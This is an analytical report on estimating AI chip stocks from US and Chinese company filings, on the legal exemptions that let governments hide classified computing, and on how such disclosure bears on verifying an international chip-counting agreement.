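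More Chinese chip designers have begun publishing accounts. Moore Threads and MetaX listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and Biren and Iluvatar CoreX listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The mainland standard requires Moore Threads and MetaX to disclose unit volumes, but it does not apply to companies listed only in Hong Kong.

The new companies are small. Moore Threads had revenue of about 438 million yuan in 2024 and MetaX about 743 million, which together almost exactly matched Cambricon's revenue that year. At Cambricon's average chip price, the two companies would have sold about 25,000 chips in total. Their filings help complete the list of Chinese designers, but most of the uncertainty about the national total remains because it comes from Huawei.

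### What the cloud companies report

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu report capital expenditure every quarter, as the US hyperscalers do, but the amounts are much smaller. Alibaba spent about 120 billion yuan (roughly $17 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure in the four quarters to September 2025. Microsoft's capital expenditure, including finance leases, was twice that in the last of those quarters alone.

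Chinese companies' spending is also harder to convert into a chip count. A Chinese cloud company may have spent money on Nvidia chips before they were banned, weaker Nvidia chips made for China, Huawei's Ascends, Cambricon's Siyuans or chips of its own design. These chips differ widely in price and even more in performance, and the companies do not report how much they spent on each.

In China, a fall in capital expenditure can reflect a shortage of chips, whereas in the United States an analyst might read it as a loss of interest in AI. Tencent's capital expenditure fell from 36.6 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2024 to 13 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Its executives attributed lower spending in 2025 partly to the limited supply of AI chips. The fall was better evidence that export controls and domestic shortages were limiting what Tencent could buy than that the company was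 losing interest in AI.

Capital expenditure also omits the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Rent normally counts as an operating cost, so a company could gain access to many more chips in a year when its capital expenditure fell.

ByteDance may have more computing power than any of these companies, but it is unlisted and publishes no regular accounts. Outsiders learn about its purchases mostly from press reports and its suppliers' filings. Cambricon earned 79.1 percent of its 2024 revenue from one unnamed customer, and independent reports put ByteDance's purchases that year at about 20,000 Siyuan 590s, or 80 percent of the total. Because the two percentages are so close, ByteDance is probably that customer.

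Cambricon's 2025 report describes four of its top five customers as new. The third largest is a long-term partner, so it is the best match for ByteDance. If that customer is ByteDance, it spent about a third more with Cambricon in 2025 but got only about 21,000 chips, because the average price had risen. This inference could be wrong, since ByteDance might also have bought chips through a server maker that the accounts list as a new customer. The estimate also covers only one supplier, and probably a small part of ByteDance's total computing power.

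### State secrets and commercial secrets

Chinese rules allow listed companies to leave out some information they would otherwise have to report, and these exemptions have become easier to use over time. *公开发行证券的公司信息披露内容与格式准则第2号* (2007), an earlier version of the annual report standard issued by the China Securities Regulatory Commission (中国证监会, CSRC), required companies to get the stock exchange's approval before withholding a commercial secret. The 2017 version let companies decide for themselves and added state secrets to the permitted reasons. Companies had to explain the omission in the report, and the CSRC could still order them to publish the information.

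More detailed rules took effect on July 1, 2025, under 中国证监会's *中国证券监督管理委员会公告〔2025〕8号* (2025), and they treat the two kinds of secrets differently. A company may withhold a commercial secret if publishing it could lead to unfair competition or seriously harm the company or someone else. It must publish the information once the reason for secrecy no longer applies, the information leaks, or rumors circulate in the market.

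A Chinese company must not reveal state secrets in its reports, in answers to investors or in interviews, and it may not advertise that its work is secret. China's State Secrets Law, as revised in 2024, broadly defines a state secret as a matter that concerns national security and interests and that the authorities have restricted to certain people for a certain time.

In an annual report, a company can replace a name with a label, combine several figures into one or omit the key detail. The 2025 rules explicitly allow companies to withhold the names of customers and suppliers. Cambricon would have good reason to do so, because the company and some of its subsidiaries are on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to them, and a named supplier could attract attention from US officials. Naming customers is optional, so anonymity alone is not evidence of a state secret.

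The Chinese government can see more than investors can. A company must record what type of information it withheld and, for a commercial secret, why. Its chairman must sign the record. The company must then send it to the local office of the CSRC and to the stock exchange within ten days of publishing the report, but investors do not receive it. The CSRC wants these records partly because some companies appeared to have abused the exemptions to avoid disclosure, as it explained when it introduced the rules.

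Cambricon could not easily use commercial secrecy to stop publishing its unit counts, because a company's exemptions should normally stay the same as when it first listed, and adding one requires solid evidence. State secrecy is the greater risk to outside analysts. If the authorities classified AI chip production as a state secret, Cambricon would have to withhold its unit counts. It published them in March 2026, eight months after the new rules took effect, so the authorities had apparently not classified them by then. US companies can also withhold some classified and commercially sensitive information.

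### The two sides compared

The table compares what the main companies publish. Chinese rules require more detail on unit volumes, but they do not cover the company whose volumes matter most.

| | US-aligned companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Occasional voluntary figures from Nvidia and Amazon | Cambricon every year, by rule; none from Huawei |
| AI chip revenue | Nvidia's data center revenue and Broadcom's AI revenue, quarterly | Cambricon quarterly; Huawei combines Ascend with other equipment |
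| Large customers | Shares of Nvidia's revenue, usually without names | Amounts for most of Cambricon's top five, without names |
| Cloud spending | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, quarterly | Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, quarterly; none from ByteDance |
| Foundry revenue by process | TSMC, quarterly | SMIC stopped in 2022 |
| Estimated sales of the largest designer | Nvidia, February–April 2026: 1.2–1.5 million chips | Huawei, all of 2025: 200,000–805,000 chips |

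The estimate for the best-documented company on each side is fairly narrow, and the worst-documented companies differ less than the last row suggests. The chip count derived from Alphabet's spending also varied more than threefold, but outsiders can narrow that range using suppliers' accounts. They can't do the same for Huawei, because SMIC's published figures don't separate AI chips and Huawei's main customers either are unlisted or don't report which chips they buy.

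The disagreement about Huawei makes little difference to the comparison between the two countries' output. Epoch AI counts over 10 million H100-equivalents sold in 2025. Huawei's share of that total would be about 1 percent using the Commerce Department's figure and between 5 and 6 percent using SemiAnalysis's. Either way, US-designed chips provided most of the new computing power. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei would raise Huawei's share only to about 10 percent.

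Estimates of China's computing power are less certain. Epoch AI estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China over two years. That range is wider than the spread of estimates for Huawei's 2025 output, so even complete accounts from Huawei would leave much of China's compute stock uncertain.

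## What US government and classified computing stays out of view?

The US government can hide who owns a cluster of AI chips, where it is and what it's used for, but it can't easily hide that the chips exist. If an agency buys chips from Nvidia or AMD, even through a contractor, the chip designer normally includes the sale in its published revenue. This limits how much secret computing there can be, but only loosely, because a cluster of 100,000 new chips would be less than 1 percent of the world's AI computing power and still be a large military asset.

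### Public machines, classified clouds and secret systems

The government announces some of its largest computers. El Capitan, a supercomputer at the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has roughly 44,500 AMD chips, each with about the same 8-bit speed as an H100. Its owner, location and size are public, but the details of its calculations are not, because the laboratory uses it mainly for classified work on nuclear weapons. The machine has about a tenth as many chips as the number of AI chips AMD probably sold in 2024, although AMD may have delivered some of El Capitan's chips before then.

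Larger public systems are planned. Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*, reported that Argonne, another Energy Department laboratory, wants a center with 100,000 GPUs. Private investors would pay for most of it, with Nvidia as an anchor partner. If those investors owned the chips, a count by owner would list computing used by government scientists as commercial.

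Some announced military machines are tiny by comparison. The Naval Postgraduate School launched an Nvidia DGX GB300 system for research on weather, oceans and cybersecurity (Edwards, 2026, *NPS Unveils NVIDIA-Built AI Supercomputer*). Nvidia sells that system as a rack of 72 chips.

Agencies also run classified work on purpose-built commercial clouds. In August 2026, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced plans to install 100,000 GPUs on secure AWS infrastructure for federal and national security work. Edwards (2026), in *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*, reported that the project is for agencies operating at "Impact Level 6" and above, where Level 6 is the Pentagon's security standard for cloud systems that hold Secret information. The project is part of Amazon's plan to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, so about 5 percent of the new chips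 would serve the government.

The government's 100,000 GPUs would cost $3.8 billion to $4.9 billion at the price of Nvidia's B300, which is $38,000 to $49,000 each. They would have the computing power of 250,000 H100s, or more if many are from the newer Rubin generation. Both estimates would be too high if the companies were counting dies instead of whole chips.

Intelligence agencies may not pay the full price for their cloud computing. Konkel (2026), in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*, reported that Amazon had offered them up to $1 billion in cloud credits. If an agency uses credits, even an exact figure for its spending would understate its computing use. The new Secret Cloud is for contractors' own classified work, which a count of government purchases would also miss.

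CoreWeave is entering the same market through a contractor. Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that CoreWeave will put its AI platform inside the sealed facilities where agencies store and analyze classified intelligence. Leidos, a defense contractor, will handle security accreditation and connect the platform to the agencies' work. CoreWeave's published power capacity might include these sites, but a single company-wide figure would not show how much of that capacity served intelligence agencies.

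Finally, the existence of some systems may be secret. Outsiders can only ask what the law allows the government and its suppliers to conceal, and how many chips could be missing from the public record.

### What companies may leave out of their filings

The main rule for companies is SEC Rule 0-6, which dates from 1968 and appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*. It forbids a company to put classified information in any document it files with the SEC or a stock exchange, even if another rule requires the disclosure. A company that thinks a filing may contain classified information must first show it to the appropriate agency. In place of the omitted material, the company files a written statement from the agency that the information is classified or that the agency has not yet decided whether it is.

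Readers can therefore tell from the agency's statement that something is missing, though not what. The Code of Federal Regulations has a nearly identical rule for documents used to sell securities, including prospectuses such as the S-1s from which analysts learned about CoreWeave's GPUs and SpaceX's data centers.

Rule 0-6 doesn't require a company to remove a classified sale from its revenue. If a chip designer sold $1 billion of chips to an intelligence agency, it could omit the agency's name and the purpose of the order and still include the $1 billion in its total revenue.

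A second exemption applies to the company's internal records. Congress created it in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, the same law that first required listed companies to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls. The current text, section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act, appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. It frees anyone cooperating with a national security agency from those duties, on several conditions:

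- The head of the agency must issue a specific written directive, using authority from the president.
- The directive must set out the facts that justify it.
- It expires after one year unless the agency renews it in writing.
- Each October, the agency head must send a summary of the directives in force to the House and Senate intelligence committees.

This exemption suspends the record-keeping duties in paragraph (2), but not the separate duty to file annual and quarterly reports. It also doesn't mention paragraph (5), which bars anyone from knowingly falsifying the company's books.

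Suppose an agency directed a server maker to keep only vague records of an order for 20,000 GPUs. The server maker's revenue would still include the payment, but an accountant reading its books might not be able to tell what it had sold. Nvidia would have recorded an ordinary sale to the server maker and would need no directive. A directive to Nvidia itself would threaten an outside count more, because auditors would have less evidence for checking Nvidia's total. The law does not require agencies to publish these directives, so outsiders can't tell whether any concern AI chips.

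Nvidia is so large that government purchases can go unreported even without an exemption. US accounting rules require companies to report any customer that provides at least 10 percent of revenue, and they treat the whole federal government as one customer. For Nvidia, that threshold is about $42 billion in fiscal 2027. At B300 prices, the government could buy roughly 900,000 to 1.1 million chips directly from Nvidia in a year without reaching it. Purchases through a server maker or a cloud company would not count toward the government's share.

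### What agencies may leave out of their accounts

Readers can't get this information from the government's own accounts either. Federal agencies follow standards from the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB), which is separate from the private board that sets rules for companies. FASAB's *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 56* (2018) lets agencies alter their public financial reports to protect classified information.

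An agency may move an amount from one line of its accounts to another without explaining the change, or omit a disclosure that other standards require, as long as its overall results and net position stay the same. An agency that bought $4 billion of AI servers, for example, could report their value under another kind of asset. Growth in the server line, a useful clue at a cloud company, could therefore be misleading at an agency.

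The standard also allows the government to move an organization from one agency's accounts to another's, which can change both agencies' totals. FASAB's official interpretations of the standard can allow further changes, and these interpretations may be classified. The public version of FASAB's *Interpretation of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 8* contains a chart of the decision process but not the classified guidance.

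Omissions under Rule 0-6 leave a trace, but FASAB deliberately prevents readers from telling which agencies have altered their reports. Every agency must print the same notice that accounting standards allow such changes, and none may reveal whether it has made any. Some commenters on the draft wanted only the agencies that had altered their reports to disclose it. FASAB rejected this because readers could then have identified those agencies and seen when the alterations began or stopped.

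The Federation of American Scientists, in *Financial Accounts May Be "Modified" to Shield Classified Programs*, called the policy an apparent departure from generally accepted accounting principles. FASAB holds that the altered reports still comply because the standard is now part of those principles. It also expected that, without the standard, agencies might have to classify their entire financial statements. The changes are still visible to auditors with security clearances, but not to anyone counting chips from public accounts.

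Intelligence budgets are even less detailed. The government publishes one total for each of two programs and classifies nearly all further detail. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the National Intelligence Program serves policymakers' strategic needs, while the Military Intelligence Program supports tactical military operations. The government publishes the national total under a 2007 law that followed a 9/11 Commission recommendation, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

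| Program | Amount appropriated | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Program | $73.3 billion (fiscal 2025) | $81.9 billion |
| Military Intelligence Program | $30.9 billion (fiscal 2026) | $50.0 billion |

The national figures come from ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) and *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The military program's appropriation comes from Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program Budget* (2026), and its request comes from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. The Department of War is the Pentagon's current name for the Defense Department.

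The military request is $19.1 billion, or 62 percent, above the 2026 appropriation. That increase alone could buy 390,000 to 500,000 B300-class chips, but nothing in the published total suggests it will. The program also has to pay for staff and all other military intelligence work. The two totals don't cover all classified spending. For example, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons budget paid for El Capitan.

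### How many chips could be missing

If the US government buys Nvidia chips through server makers and keeps them in its own secret data centers, trackers would count those chips in Nvidia's total but not in any named company's holdings. The chips would then fall within the roughly one-quarter of Nvidia computing power that Epoch AI can't assign to an owner.

The size of that quarter can be estimated from figures for the end of 2025. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, including about 3.75 million from Google's TPUs and 0.9 million from Amazon's Trainium2. Allowing another 1.5 million for AMD, Huawei and smaller designers leaves about 14 million for Nvidia, and a quarter of that is about 3.5 million.

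Most of these chips probably belong to owners other than the US government. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own a majority of them, which would leave at most 1.75 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting the 120,000 that Tesla disclosed leaves about 1.6 million, and other companies, universities and foreign national projects must own some of those. Nvidia attributed 15 percent of its 2025 data center revenue to national AI projects outside the United States, with customers mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Many of those projects belong to neoclouds, so subtracting the whole 15 percent would subtract some chips twice.

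Chip accounting alone can't rule out a secret government system of up to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which is almost as much computing power as the 1.74 million or so that OpenAI used at the time.

Cost and electricity make a system of that size much less likely. It would need about 640,000 B300s and cost $24 billion to $31 billion. That is between 23 and 30 percent of the two intelligence appropriations combined, although the government could spread the cost over several years or use other budgets. Epoch AI estimates that each B300 draws about 2,260 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. The system would need about 1.4 gigawatts before cooling, roughly three-quarters of what OpenAI reported for all its computing at the end of 2025.

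A cluster of 100,000 B300s, equivalent to 250,000 H100s, is easier to imagine. The chips would cost about 4 to 5 percent of one year's combined intelligence appropriations and draw about 226 megawatts. The government could divide them among several sites, each small enough to pass for an ordinary data center. The table compares this cluster with other totals.

| Total | H100-equivalents | The cluster as a share |
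|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2026 (projected) | 45 million | 0.6% |
| Nvidia chips with no named owner, end of 2025 | 3.5 million | 7% |
| Computing used by OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 14% |
| China's official AI computing total, end of 2025 | about 1.6 million | 16% |

The last comparison assumes that the Chinese figure measures 16-bit arithmetic. If it does, a cluster too small to affect an estimate of the world's compute stock would equal almost a sixth of the AI computing power China officially reports.

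### Where the argument is weakest

Buying through contractors barely affects the count of chips, but it can hide who owns them. For example, AMD's chips for El Capitan reached the government through the machine's builder, Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Outsiders could not have identified Livermore as the owner from AMD's accounts alone, and they know it only because the government announced the machine.

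Cloud computing is a bigger problem for the ceiling of 1.6 million, which covers chips owned in secret but misses those that agencies use through the cloud. When an agency uses Amazon's chips, they are counted in Amazon's holdings, not in the unassigned quarter. The five largest cloud companies owned about 60 percent of Nvidia's total, or roughly 8.4 million H100-equivalents, at the end of 2025. If 5 percent of that served classified work, the same share as in Amazon's planned expansion, it would add 420,000. There is no evidence that the share was that high in 2025.

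If a government agency designed its own AI chip and paid a foundry to make it, no chip designer would report a sale. Trackers such as Epoch AI, which build their totals from known designers, would miss it.

The accounts of foundries and memory makers would reveal only a very large program of this kind, so a program a twentieth the size of Nvidia's could go unnoticed. At Nvidia's output in the spring of 2026, that would be 60,000 to 75,000 chips a quarter, or 240,000 to 300,000 a year. This is the argument's largest weakness in theory, but an agency could buy Nvidia's chips instead, and designing a competitive one would take years and a large engineering team.

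A sale of one cluster's chips would also be hard for outsiders to detect if the designer kept it out of its books. If Nvidia omitted the revenue from 100,000 B300s, it would still have to pay about $780 million to produce them. That is less than 3 percent of its production costs in the October 2026 quarter, so neither its profit margin nor TSMC's sales would look odd. Section 13(b)(3) does not permit Nvidia to misstate its revenue, and the company would have to mislead its investors as well as keep the sale secret.

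The argument therefore holds for a rough count of US-aligned chips, because any plausible secret purchases are smaller than the errors analysts already make about chip prices. It is much weaker as evidence about government computing, where the uncertainty is several times larger than the biggest machine the government has announced.

### The view from Beijing

Chinese analysts use company reports to follow commercial computing, but they can learn little from them about what would matter most to a military planner, such as how much computing US intelligence agencies have, where it is and what they use it for. US analysts face a similar gap, because Chinese companies are also barred from revealing state secrets.

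Some information about US government computing is public. Readers in China could learn in August 2026 that Amazon planned to provide 100,000 GPUs for classified and other government work, before the company had installed them. Suppliers' announcements of such contracts can reveal more than an agency's accounts do. Chinese intelligence services may also use satellite images, spies or stolen documents, which don't depend on financial disclosure.

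Even with a complete list of government-owned chips, Chinese planners would not know how much computing the US military could use in a crisis. The government could rent more from Amazon or CoreWeave, subject to security requirements, without any change in who owns the chips. A cautious planner might therefore treat much of the commercial stock as potentially available to the military. Company reports describe that stock best, but they can't show how much of it the government would take.

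The other source Chinese analysts could use is the Pentagon's voluntary disclosure, which may be shrinking. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 experts urged officials to share more about the work of the Pentagon's main AI office, as its predecessor had done. This came after President Trump ordered a new name for the office and the department redesigned its website.

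## Does one-sided disclosure help or hinder an agreement to count chips?

Published company accounts would let China make a rough check of a US chip declaration from the first day of an agreement, at almost no cost. They would do little to help the United States check a Chinese declaration, and they might leave the United States with less to offer in exchange for one. It would still have a good deal to offer, because an agreement would need details that companies don't give investors. Published research covers how to verify AI agreements and why arms control usually fails, but applying it to company accounts takes a good deal of inference.

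### How verification proposals use financial records

Governments could look for secret data centers partly by tracking financial transactions. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect them, five of which need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. One of the five is financial intelligence, in which governments would have banks report large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, watch payments to known chipmakers and compare the results with customs records. The precedent is the US system of suspicious activity reports. In the early 2010s, one bank's report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million.

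Bank records show the payer, recipient and date of each payment, while a company's quarterly report adds thousands of sales together. But governments mostly see payments that pass through their own banks or their allies' banks. Wasil and colleagues note that a country could evade financial monitoring with shell companies, and customs monitoring by making its own chips. This weakness is serious in China's case, because a Huawei chip that SMIC makes and a Chinese cloud company buys never crosses a border, and the buyer can pay in yuan through a Chinese bank.

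Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish the computing a state declares from the computing it does not. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared chips did what the state claimed and that no one was hiding data centers or large, scattered collections of chips. Company accounts are useful mainly for finding hidden chips. The researchers, most of them at the think tank RAND, propose six main layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They class open-source information and satellite images as less robust supplements.

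The most ambitious proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use. To find existing chips, the coalition would combine mandatory reporting and supply-chain records with intelligence, power monitoring, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

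That draft would ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B300s would exceed the limit. Company accounts can't help enforce a rule that strict, because an error of even 2 percent in a world stock of 45 million H100-equivalents would be 900,000 H100-equivalents, about 56,000 times the limit. The accounts are better suited to a more modest agreement, in which each state declares a national total and the other looks for large gaps.

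### Checking a declaration against reported revenue

Suppose a US chip designer sells 4.6 million AI chips in a year and reports $200 billion in revenue from them. These figures are invented, but Nvidia's compute revenue for February to October 2026 was probably a little higher. The designer's average price is about $43,500 per chip, but outsiders know only that it is between $38,000 and $49,000, which is Epoch AI's range for the B300.

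The US government then declares how many chips the designer sold. Chinese analysts can test the declaration by calculating the price it implies:

implied price = reported chip revenue ÷ declared number of chips

| Chips left out | Chips declared | Implied price | Would analysts notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 million | $43,500 | Nothing to notice |
| 100,000 | 4.5 million | $44,400 | No |
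| 500,000 | 4.1 million | $48,800 | Probably not |
| 1 million | 3.6 million | $55,600 | Yes |

With 1 million chips missing, the implied price would be higher than even Apple reportedly paid. That would justify a question but wouldn't prove cheating, because customers might have bought more expensive versions. The number of chips the government could hide also depends on the designer's true price. If that price were $38,000, the designer would have sold 5.3 million chips, and the government could leave out 1.2 million before the implied price passed $49,000.

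An agreement could make the check much more precise by letting accountants from the other side, or from a neutral body, see the designer's invoices. If they established the average price to within 2 percent, an omission of 100,000 chips would be just large enough to notice.

The government could also declare the right number of chips sold but misstate where they went. If it described 300,000 chips in US data centers as exports to Malaysia, the designer's total would still match its revenue. Malaysia's import records might expose the lie, but a treaty between only the United States and China would not oblige Malaysia to share them.

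US analysts couldn't do the same calculation for Huawei, which doesn't publish its AI chip revenue. Outside estimates of its 2025 output run from 200,000 to 805,000 chips, so a Chinese declaration anywhere in that range would have been consistent with at least one estimate. If Huawei made 800,000, China could have left out three-quarters of them and still declared a number within the range. In the US example, analysts would become suspicious once the government left out more than about a tenth.

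In computing power, however, those 600,000 missing Huawei chips would equal about 400,000 H100s, while 500,000 missing B300s would equal 1.25 million. Washington would be much less sure of China's total in percentage terms, but China might have to worry about more undeclared computing power on the US side. Smuggled chips could make China's undeclared computing power the larger of the two, since the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of them for 2024 and 2025 is 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

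### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms control is rare partly because the monitoring it requires can endanger the monitored state. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. Where no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the two states can't reach a deal, even if both would benefit from one.

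The political scientists set out the transparency requirement in a mathematical model. In simplified notation, a state will not cheat if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

- **λ** is the chance that a secret arms program succeeds in a given period.
- **τ** is the chance that the other state detects a program that has not yet succeeded.
- **S** is the value of the agreement to both states together, compared with its collapse.
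- **G** is what the cheater gains from success, compared with the outcome if the agreement collapses.
- **k** is the cost of the secret program.
- **δ** is a discount factor, slightly below 1, that reduces the value of future gains.

The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. As an invented example, let S be 10, G be 30 and k be 1, and ignore discounting. If the program has a 20 percent chance of success in each period, the other state needs at least a 37.5 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 30 percent and nothing else changes, the required chance of detection rises to about 71 percent.

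States need closer monitoring when cheating is quick or would greatly shift the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. By the same reasoning, a rough count could be enough for an agreement to declare national chip totals if a few hundred thousand hidden chips would not change the balance of power. Whether they would is a military judgment that can't be made from chip statistics alone.

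Sometimes a state can meet the transparency requirement without help from the other side. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because shipyards took years to build battleships and usually built them in the open, where spies and newspapers could count them. Similar limits on aircraft and armies failed, since governments could quickly convert civilian aircraft factories and call up reserves. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to freeze their nuclear forces in the 1960s, but they reached an agreement in SALT I after satellites had made missile silos easier to count.

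### Why openness could help

Financial reports could help China check a US declaration of US-designed chips, somewhat as newspapers helped countries check each other's battleships. This is an inference from Coe and Vaynman's cases. Chinese analysts already estimate Nvidia's output from its revenue, so they could compare a US declaration with their own figures on the day it appeared, without visas, inspectors or access to a data center.

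A false US declaration would also be harder to sustain than secrecy alone. If the government left out a million chips, it would need Nvidia either to hide the revenue or to explain an implausible price per chip to its shareholders. Figures from TSMC, the memory makers and the cloud companies would also be inconsistent with the declaration. An agreement could benefit from these checks without requiring new records.

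Published accounts would also be valuable because of Taiwan's disputed status. Beijing claims the island as part of China, so it would be extremely hard to negotiate a treaty that sent Chinese inspectors to TSMC's factories there or treated Taiwan as a separate party. TSMC's revenue reports give Beijing some of the information that inspections would provide, without any agreement about Taiwan.

Washington would also give up little by declaring what is already public. Coe and Vaynman compare two hypothetical states. In the first, a free press covers economic and military affairs, and civilian companies own the sites that inspectors would visit. In the second, the government controls the press and the military runs the sites. Inspections expose fewer secrets in the first state because outsiders already know more about it. The United States resembles the first state in most respects, but China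 resembles the second only partly, because companies such as Alibaba and Tencent own many of its data centers.

Chips are much harder to count than battleships, though. Nvidia sells about 100,000 chips a week, while a battleship took years to build. Nvidia's revenue also doesn't show which data center received a chip, whereas someone who saw a battleship in a shipyard knew where it was.

The same chips serve both civilian and military users. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 kinds of military technology by how easily outsiders could tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy used each one. States had reached almost no agreements on widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons. Outsiders need intrusive inspections to detect cheating with such technologies,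 which can expose many unrelated secrets.

AI chips appear to belong in that group, since the same Nvidia GPU can run a shopping assistant or analyze military intelligence. But counting all chips would not require distinguishing military from civilian ones, so an agreement to count chips would be easier to verify than one to limit military AI. Inspectors who visited data centers to count chips could still learn commercial and military secrets, so an agreement would be easier to accept if it relied on purchase records and factory counts where possible.

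### Why it could hinder

Corporate disclosure could weaken Washington's bargaining position, because the United States can't easily trade information that China can already read in Nvidia's quarterly results. China would be giving up secret information in exchange for official confirmation of mostly public information, so its negotiators could reasonably ask for something else in return, such as looser export controls.

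This is an inference, but it fits a familiar problem in arms control. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a trade-off, first identified by the economist Thomas Schelling, between the benefits both sides would share and each side's desire for the best terms. It also points out that rivals must be open to a deal in principle before verification methods matter. Better US disclosure therefore won't create an agreement if China doesn't want one.

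A full declaration could also harm China's security. If it named the factories, suppliers and buyers of Chinese AI chips, US officials would know where tighter export controls would do the most damage. Coe and Vaynman's security requirement addresses this danger, because Washington might value the information more than the agreement.

Even a national total alone might reveal weakness. In the 1930s, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would show how far its stocks of war material had fallen. British ministers feared that France would then doubt Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. China might likewise not want its rivals to know exactly how few advanced chips it has, though its official computing statistics already give a rough idea.

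Smuggled chips would complicate China's first declaration. Including them would confirm that buyers had evaded US export controls, and serial numbers could help US investigators find the sellers, but leaving them out would make the declaration false. An agreement might need an amnesty for smuggled chips already in China, which would be hard to defend in Washington because it would reward the smuggling.

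The United States would also object, because it couldn't check China's declaration nearly as well as China could check the US one. Members of Congress might think the agreement restrained American companies while leaving most of Huawei's output uncertain. China would object to losing secrecy, so each government might conclude that the other was getting the better deal.

### What Washington could still offer

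The bargaining objection overstates how much information China already has. No treaty requires investor reports, and Nvidia can stop publishing a figure that the law doesn't require, as it did when it changed its revenue categories. The reports don't list chips by serial number or identify the buildings they are in. They also give Chinese officials no right to question a discrepancy.

The United States could therefore offer an inventory by serial number, a promise to keep providing it and a procedure for resolving doubts. These would be much more useful to China than another statement of Nvidia's revenue. The United States would also give up more, since a list of sites would help an enemy choose targets. The argument that the United States gives up little holds for national totals but is much weaker for detailed inventories.

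The United States and China could accept identical duties even though they start with different amounts of information about each other. Each would declare its chips in the same form and let the other check its production. China would also have American companies' accounts as an extra source. Washington would have to rely more on the agreed checks, so it would probably insist on stronger ones than China would need.

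Coe and Vaynman's account of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows how negotiators can reduce the security risk of such checks. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites. The Soviet Union refused, and US officials eventually realized that they couldn't accept the same inspections at their own sites. In later talks, the United States proposed access to only one production facility. It also devised a sensor that would reveal whether a missile leaving the facility was a banned type without exposing the technical details of other missiles.

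Inspectors might count finished AI chips as they leave a packaging plant, without seeing the designs or the buyers' names. Wasil and colleagues include inspections of chip factories among their ten methods, partly to establish how many chips a factory makes. Counts at Chinese plants would supply the chip numbers that SMIC's accounts leave out. They would miss smuggled chips and chips from undeclared plants, so inspectors would still need other evidence.

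Coe and Vaynman suggest another option, a neutral third party that could have full access but report only whether a state was complying. An accounting body, for example, might compare Huawei's invoices with China's declaration and tell Washington only whether they matched. Both sides would have to trust the body to catch cheating and keep what it learned secret. Chinese officials might doubt that any organization with enough chip expertise was free of US influence.

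A Chinese refusal also wouldn't necessarily mean that China was hiding chips. Before the 2003 war, Iraq obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the office responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal security. US officials took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction left, and that the regime obstructed inspections because it feared they would help the United States overthrow it. China's secrecy about Huawei could likewise protect the company's suppliers from US sanctions, so it isn't good evidence of a large hidden stock.

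### Classified computing as China's grievance

Chinese negotiators could also complain about unequal disclosure, because company reports reveal little about classified US computing. If the US declared only commercial data centers, China could argue that Washington was demanding Huawei's secrets while concealing the computers most relevant to a conflict. This is an inference, and Chinese officials may care more about other issues.

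Chinese military computing is secret too, so both countries' declarations would be incomplete. A cluster of 100,000 B300s is too small for outsiders to detect from Nvidia's accounts. The United States could declare one total for all classified computing, without naming agencies or sites. China could check that total only loosely, just as the United States could only loosely check an unsupported figure for Huawei.

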